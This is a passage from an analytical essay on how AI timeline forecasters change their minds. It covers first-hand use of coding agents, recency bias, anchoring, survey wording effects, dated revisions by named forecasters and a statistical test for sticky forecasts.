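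He applied this to his own 2021 estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070. He had given the necessary AI systems a 65% chance of existing by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He expected to be more worried than that if he were actually facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion.

The weak point is deciding whether to trust the imagined reaction. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have more data, but admits this is a judgment call. He also notices people reacting too little up close, because an AI winning a mathematics medal seems less momentous to someone still in the same flat with the same back pain.

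His essay is about risk, but the exercise also works for timelines. A forecaster who expects agents to handle week-long projects by next year can ask now what probability they would give to AGI by 2032 on the day they first used such an agent.

### October 2025 to early 2026

The best-known recent case of many people changing their minds after using an AI system began in a period of pessimism. According to Wiblin, people in October 2025 thought reasoning models were generalising less than they had hoped and found agents too unreliable to use. He was preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, which he later called perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

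Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, and in December programmers posted whole games and apps that it had built in 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. By the time Wiblin published his video in January, opinion had reversed.

He revised his own estimate more moderately. In January he said he would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he thought 2027 was imaginable and 2028 plausible if trends continued, but by then he was also relying on revenue, company reports and test results.

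The most quoted person to change his view was Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) described him as completely reversing his position within three months, and Wiblin also presented the change as a reversal, but Karpathy's own words support a narrower claim.

### What Karpathy changed his mind about

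In Patel's October interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy objected to calling 2025 the year of agents and preferred "the decade of agents". By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern, and he said such agents did not work yet because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well and couldn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve, based on his intuition from some 15 years in the field.

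He also called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day. According to Fortune (2025), he used the widely repeated word "slop" when complaining that the industry was pretending the models were amazing when they were not.

Karpathy was disappointed partly because he had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot, and had found coding agents unhelpful for it. He said they were good at routine code, but nanochat was unusual and they kept misreading it as something more conventional. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this explanation, noticed that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent". Willison agreed that agents able to replace a human worker wouldn't arrive in 2025, but he thought good coding agents already existed.

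On 26 December, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool that came without a manual (post reproduced in full in Weichart, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*). In a reply the same day, he said that the tool mostly shot pellets or misfired, but occasionally produced a laser beam that melted the problem. Availability bias would make the occasional striking success easier to remember than the more common weak results and misfires.

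He later said that in November he had written about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. The agents still made subtle conceptual mistakes, and he advised people to watch them closely on any code that mattered. In a March interview, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*).

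All these later statements are about writing software, and none gives a new date for AGI or withdraws the ten-year estimate. They are evidence that he changed his view of present tools, but they don't show whether he changed his estimate. His new view of the tools is compatible with the ten-year estimate, because better coding agents do not by themselves supply the memory and general computer skills he had said were missing.

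Karpathy's changing descriptions of the earlier tools show another difficulty with personal testimony. In October 2025 he called them extremely impressive. In February 2026 he wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". In an April talk, published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he said they had been helpful but had sometimes needed correcting. The February description makes the improvement look much larger than the other two do.

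He also said in April that he had been on a break in December and had more time. He began by accepting one piece of code, asked for more, and eventually couldn't remember when he had last made a correction. Both the models and how much he used them had changed, so his experience can't show how much of the difference came from the models.

### A steady trend can feel like a jump

Wiblin suggests that people's reaction may have been the only surprising thing. He points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose as fast in the autumn, when people were gloomy, as it did in the winter, when they were excited.

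He also offers a mechanism. As models improved, they became less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task, until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it by hand. The table shows how this could work for an invented 100-step job in which any error ruins the result. Doing the job by hand takes two hours. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes one, but if the agent fails, the user must then do the job by hand.

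| Chance of error at each step | Chance that the agent succeeds | Average time if the user tries the agent first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 2.7 hours |
| 1% | 37% | 2.3 hours |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.25% | 78% | 1.4 hours |

Although the error rate falls steadily, halving from each row to the next, a sensible user would do every such job by hand in the first two rows and delegate every one in the last two. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of job that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing, so a user could experience a sudden switch like this while the time horizon doubles steadily. Karpathy's change from 20% to 80% is the kind this model would produce.

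The point at which agents become reliable enough for people to trust them with whole projects is still informative, because nobody knew beforehand how reliable they had to be. It is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, and a sudden change in someone's working day does not show that progress has suddenly accelerated.

Wiblin's observation doesn't prove that everyone overreacted, though, because the index is a poor measure of progress in coding alone, and Opus 4.5 exceeded Greenblatt's expectations too.

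### What use reveals and what it hides

People who use a system for their own work can learn things that benchmarks miss. They see whether it can handle an unusual codebase, whether it catches its own mistakes, and how much checking it needs. They can also try tasks that no developer has trained it to pass. The programmers who changed how they worked in December 2025 acted on this kind of evidence.

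Users' estimates of how much time AI saves them are less reliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed on about half the tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that weeks of first-hand use can leave a mistaken belief almost uncorrected.

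Different people also use very different systems. In April 2026, Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode failed at simple questions while its most expensive coding agent could spend an hour restructuring a codebase. Willison noted that the voice mode ran on a much older model, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Two people could have tried "ChatGPT" on the same day and drawn opposite conclusions because they were using models about two years apart.

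Even users of the best system see only how it handles the tasks they give it. Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result and where developers concentrate their training, and coding meets both conditions. Programmers who judge by their own work are therefore likely to overestimate progress in other fields, while people whose work is hard to check may underestimate progress in coding. Many AI forecasters write software, so overestimating is probably the more common error among them.

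### The last person one talked to

Conversations can have the same effect as using a system. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski says that for several years his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Tsvi, who doubts that AGI is near, and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

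This is unusually direct testimony of recency bias. Some of the movement may have come from learning new arguments. But an argument learned from Tsvi should still count after the next meeting with Kokotajlo. Demski's median instead returned to its old value with each change of company, which suggests that Demski was forgetting or neglecting earlier arguments.

Carlsmith relays Katja Grace's explanation that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind when they make an estimate. Different parts come to mind on different days, so the estimate changes even though the person has learned nothing new. Repeated swings soon add up to more belief movement than a coherent forecaster should expect. Listing the main arguments on both sides and reading the list before giving an estimate would help reduce these swings.

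Demski's timelines had also shortened on average over the years. He attributes this to OpenAI's o1, which convinced him that the leading companies could change their methods when an old one stopped producing gains, and to *AI 2027*, which persuaded him that AI could reach superintelligence without improving steadily at everything. He entered the debate partly to test his current view.

### Evidence from before and after

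The ideal study would ask people for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, give a random half of them a new system to use, and then ask everyone again. METR's trial had a similar design but measured beliefs about productivity. Without such a study, the claim that first-hand use distorts timeline estimates is an inference from general psychology and individual testimony.

Surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT are weak evidence of how first-hand use affects timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of AI researchers from mid-2022 and late 2023. In the first survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the second, that date moved up to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys, but so did a lot of other news, and the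 comparison doesn't separate researchers who changed their minds after using these systems from those who had followed the test results.

Hands-on use was clearly not necessary for a large revision, since Cotra and Lifland made theirs months before anyone could talk to ChatGPT.

### Comparing the encounter with a written forecast

A forecaster impressed by a new system can ask what it did that their stated model had not predicted. For Carlsmith in 2023, the answer was very little, so the system itself gave him little reason to change a carefully considered estimate. Useful agents came about a year earlier than Wiblin might have guessed, which did justify an update. Karpathy had written in mid-November 2025 that AI could learn any task whose results a computer could check. Rapid progress in coding fits that view, although its timing evidently surprised him. He gave no probabilities for the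 stages leading to his ten-year estimate, so nobody can calculate how far December's progress should have moved it.

The comparison works better if the forecaster writes down her prediction before trying the system. Suppose she picks ten jobs from her own backlog. If agents are improving as she expects, a new one should have a 60% chance of completing each job. If they are improving faster, the chance is 85%. She gives the faster case a 20% probability. She puts the probability of AGI by 2032 at 40% in that case and 20% otherwise, so her overall probability is 24%.

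| Jobs completed | Likelihood ratio for faster progress | Chance of faster progress | AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | 13% | 23% |
| 9 of 10 | 8.6 | 68% | 34% |

Seven completed jobs should lower her estimate by a point, because that result is slightly more likely if progress is ordinary. This holds even though it could easily be the most impressive thing she has seen a computer do. Nine completed jobs should raise her estimate by ten points, or by less if the jobs resemble each other.

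## Earlier dates as anchors

A written forecast helps a forecaster judge whether a new system should surprise them. But the number can also influence their next estimate, even when they should ignore it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen or stated.

In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

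### Someone else's date, one's own date, and a good prior

A forecaster who barely changes their estimate after major news may be anchored on a date they heard from someone else, may be reluctant to abandon a date they have published, or may have good reasons for moving slowly. A list of their dates doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other people's dates can influence a forecast for good or bad reasons. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. AI Futures Project reports that he had forgotten exactly why, but said it was at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. He was right to move if they gave him arguments or knew things he didn't, but he was anchoring if 2035 had merely come to sound normal.

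Anchors can also influence a mathematical model through its inputs. In August 2026, the group estimated the date of the Automated Coder from time horizons, from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and from company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters had guessed many of the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified model before he set his inputs for the programming speed-up. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence if the same earlier date influenced all the guesses.

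This group's record shows little reluctance to leave a published date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his single most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". His median moved by about another year and a half within four months of publication.

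He still measures progress against the scenario. In August 2026 he judged that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier. The scenario deserved some weight because its detailed predictions had turned out roughly right, and one month is a small adjustment.

A well-founded prior can justify a small change in a forecast. Suppose two people expect AGI in 2045, and a new analysis points to 2030 with a standard error of 15 years. The standard deviation of the first person's prior is 5 years, and the second's is 15. If all the errors follow normal distributions, each person should weight the two dates in inverse proportion to their variances. The first gives the analysis a weight of 10% and moves to mid-2043. The second gives it 50% and moves to mid-2037. The first person isn't anchoring if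 they can explain why their prior is so narrow.

Lifland had a prior of this kind in April 2025. The *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, which is slightly more capable than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. His own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he couldn't identify. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he expected full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027. Even the model's date then looked too late to him, so it is still unclear whether his caution helped.

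### Surveys of AI researchers

The surveys of AI researchers from before and after ChatGPT's release are part of a longer series by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group asks researchers who have published at major AI conferences when they expect unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks when they expect machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of each.

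| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | – | – |

The two questions should have nearly the same answer, since an occupation consists of tasks. Scott Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Grace included both to measure the effect of wording. Researchers answered the occupations question after considering a list of particular jobs. Alexander suspects that many of them had never thought about human-level AI in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, which is when small changes in wording matter most.

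Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the answer. In 2016, some researchers gave the year when AI would have a 50% chance of mastering a particular image task, and their median was 2020. Others gave the chance that AI would master it by 2026, and their median was 50%, which puts the same milestone six years later. The year in the second question may have acted as an anchor, but people also often say 50% when they have no idea.

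The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is about twice the gap in the image example but only a sixth of the 2016 gap between tasks and occupations. The five-year shift after 2023 is smaller than both gaps. But a consistent difference in wording can't cause a shift between surveys that ask the same questions. The wording effects mainly cast doubt on the dates themselves, since the same experts' forecast could be quoted as either 2047 or 2116.

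Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The shift is more convincing because both medians moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Some of the 2023 shift may come from a change in the sample, because Grace and her colleagues recruited from six publication venues that year and only two in 2022.

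Reluctance to abandon a published date can't explain why timeline estimates moved slowly before 2022. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so most had no earlier answer to defend.

### Dated revisions by named forecasters

People who repeatedly publish forecasts provide a better record of how forecasters change their minds. The table covers revisions since the start of 2025. Dates are medians, and percentages are probabilities for a fixed deadline.

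| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 to 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 to 2031 | Results of the *AI 2027* model |
| Jul 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| Aug 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 | Greenblatt's arguments |
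| Aug 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% to 15% | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
| Aug 2025 | Wildeford | AGI | 2033, unchanged | GPT-5 matched the trend |
| Nov 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 to 2035 | Early results of a new model |
| Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 to Dec 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | New AI models, a faster trend and a lower requirement |
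| Apr 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | New AI models and a faster trend |
| Apr 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 15% to 26% | Performance on easily checked software tasks |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to Nov 2027 | New forecasting methods |
| Aug 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 to Jan 2030 | New forecasting methods |
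| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, published his first forecast in August 2026. His version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

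In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. But her forecast, like Lifland's earlier revisions, was for a different event from the ones in most of these rows.

### New evidence or a new model?

Many of the changes in the table came from work on the forecasting method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. This new judgment about how progress works could change the date even if no AI system had performed worse than expected.

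The individual forecasters' estimates changed less than the model's. Lifland's median for superhuman coding went from 2030 in April 2025 to early 2032 at the start of 2026, and the 2032 date was for a slightly easier milestone. He had never fully trusted the old model, so his own estimate needed less revision.

The April 2026 revisions resulted from a shorter doubling time, Kokotajlo's cut in the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, and AI Futures Project's switch to METR's new task suite.

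A simple extrapolation roughly shows how much each change mattered to him. The longest 80% time horizon that spring was 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, and reaching one working year takes 10.4.

| Assumptions | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Three years of work, doubling every 5.5 months | 66 months |
| Three years of work, doubling every 4 months | 48 months |
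| One year of work, doubling every 4 months | 42 months |

The faster doubling time removes 18 months, and the lower requirement removes another 6. If the requirement changes first, it removes almost 9 months. The lower requirement therefore accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the total, depending on the order. These figures only illustrate the split, because the group's real model also allows progress to accelerate.

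Even this split doesn't fully separate evidence from modelling. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement in his model because a new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. Part of the faster doubling time came from METR's retesting of old AI systems.

A forecaster can also seem to have changed their mind when only the question has changed. In August 2026, AI Futures Project began to assume that governments would not slow AI development. Before then, it had implied that its dates allowed for such delays, although some members had assumed there would be none. A member who had allowed for them would give an earlier date under the new assumption, even without any news about AI.

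The November revision is the clearest case of new evidence, and it shows how an old forecast can serve as a prior. Lifland and colleagues reused their existing model but kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. Simple extrapolations of recent trends, one of which was a stripped-down version of the same model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

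The full model led to a larger update than the simple extrapolations, partly because it includes automation speeding up further automation. But the observed speed-up had less than a 4% chance under the model, so filtering for futures that matched it left only the most aggressive ones. A model that has just failed this badly may also be wrong about what follows. When the group also required the remaining futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong with the model.

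Many other people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear an AI takeover used to worry mainly about the next decade and now worry about the next few years. Most had read the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more and better evidence.

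Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Naam used different data to argue against such early dates. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

### A test for stickiness

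Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, set out a test for whether forecasters hold on to old numbers. Suppose someone repeatedly forecasts the same quantity, such as next year's economic growth. If each forecast is the average outcome they expect given everything they know, they should expect the next revision to be zero on average. What they know includes their last revision, so it can't help predict the next one, and successive revisions should be uncorrelated. A run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is absorbing news too slowly.

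The effect of anchoring on this test is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster moves only a fraction λ of the way from the old published date to the date that the evidence now justifies:

new date = old date + λ × (justified date − old date)

If one piece of news moves the justified date from 2040 to 2030 and λ is 0.5, the forecaster publishes 2035, then 2032.5, then 2031.25, making three revisions in the same direction. If the justified date keeps changing unpredictably, the correlation between successive revisions is 1 − λ, or 0.5 here. For a forecaster who adjusts fully, the correlation is zero.

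Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI do move in runs. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. It moved later three times between February 2025 and January 2026. In 2026 the group reported earlier dates in April, August and November. Lifland's moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, then later twice, and then earlier three times in 2026. (These counts leave out changes of less than a year that might only reflect how the group converted a stated year into a date.)

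Each forecaster therefore made ten revisions and changed direction at only two of nine opportunities. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer changes would be about 9%. The two records aren't independent evidence, because the men work together, share a model and read the same news.

A 9% result is weak evidence of stickiness, and there are other reasons to discount it. Medians are not averages, so even a coherent forecaster's median can drift later when nothing happens. Kokotajlo's early dates refer to different milestones, and the group estimated the first two from the probabilities he had given for 2040. Work on a model can also produce several moves in the same direction. In July 2025, Lifland corrected one model and moved his date later. He moved it later again in November after seeing results from that model's replacement. If he expected in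 July that further work would push the date later, he should have moved it further then, but his notes do not record whether he did expect that.

Lifland's shift from 2060 to 2031 looks more like underreaction, since he moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. In 2022 he said he had badly underestimated progress. But GPT-4 and o1 came out while he was making these revisions, so he was also responding to news he couldn't have used at the start.

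The result also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later, and over 2026 he reversed most or all of that change. The same record looks more like overreaction followed by correction when measured year by year. Greenblatt's probability for a fixed deadline is better suited to the test, but it has only two revisions, which went in opposite directions. Both series are too short to establish either error.

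### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

Alexander describes Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that people always predict that human-level AI is about 30 years away. Anyone who follows this law anchors on a number of years that sounds reasonable, so their predicted date moves later every year.

In the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave dates for the same 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The average change would have been zero if they had kept the same dates, and six years if they had kept each milestone the same number of years away. The median change was three years. Of the 32 dates, 27 moved later, 7 of them by at least six years.

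A change of three years doesn't prove anchoring, because moving a date later can be reasonable when a milestone hasn't arrived. Alexander's better evidence is that the researchers didn't seem to know what AI could already do. In 2022 they expected AI to become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT met five other milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

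Their answers about high-level machine intelligence do not follow Platt's law. The date when machines could do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 17 in December 2024. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI fits the law much better, since it stayed roughly two years away from late 2024 to mid-2026.

### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made more varied statements about when AGI will arrive than his critics suggest. Critics often accuse company leaders of pushing back their AGI forecasts as time passes, and they usually cite Amodei, saying he has promised AGI in "two to three years" for several years running.

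| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but could also take much longer |
| January 2025 | He is more confident than ever that powerful capabilities are close, in the next two to three years |
| March 2025 | Anthropic tells the US government that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
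| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about that submission says it expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |

Amodei said "two or three years" in both 2023 and 2025, but about different milestones. In 2023 he was talking about an AI that can pass for an educated person in conversation. That is a far lower bar than powerful AI, which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks. After he defined powerful AI, his forecast date for it stayed fairly steady. Redwood Research notes that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed something like the early-2027 forecast in September 2025, when that date was about a year and a half away.

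The stated confidence changed more than the date did. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's blog post attributes the words "we expect" to Amodei's 2024 essay, in which Amodei wrote "could". The wording matters when a forecaster is accused of rolling the date forward. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years and repeats this every three years, there is a 51% chance that three such periods pass without AGI. If they give it a 50% chance each time, the chance of three misses is only 12.5%. Repeated misses therefore count much more heavily against someone who says "expect" than against someone who says "could".

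Amodei's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true, though it called the situation complicated. This fits the pattern Todd found, in which company leaders were too early but by a modest amount. Being consistently somewhat early is a different error from predicting a date that never gets closer.

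It is still an open question whether the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was reasonable. In late 2025, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance. He also worked out a schedule that would lead to powerful AI in March 2027, in which research engineers would work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would fully automate their work by December. By August, he estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times for all AI research labour, which suggested that progress was well behind this schedule.

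METR's November assessment, by contrast, makes the forecast look less far-fetched than it did when Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance. Greenblatt had guessed that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress as a whole only about 70% faster. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress from METR's report, which by Greenblatt's conversion would put Anthropic between the September and December stages of the schedule. The conversion is rough, though, AI may be helping in ways other than engineering, and METR's own range was wide.

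He proposed treating the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. A single miss would not discredit a forecaster who had meant a 50% chance. If Amodei then gave a new date two or three years away, it would be useful to ask whether he could name something he had learned that justified it.
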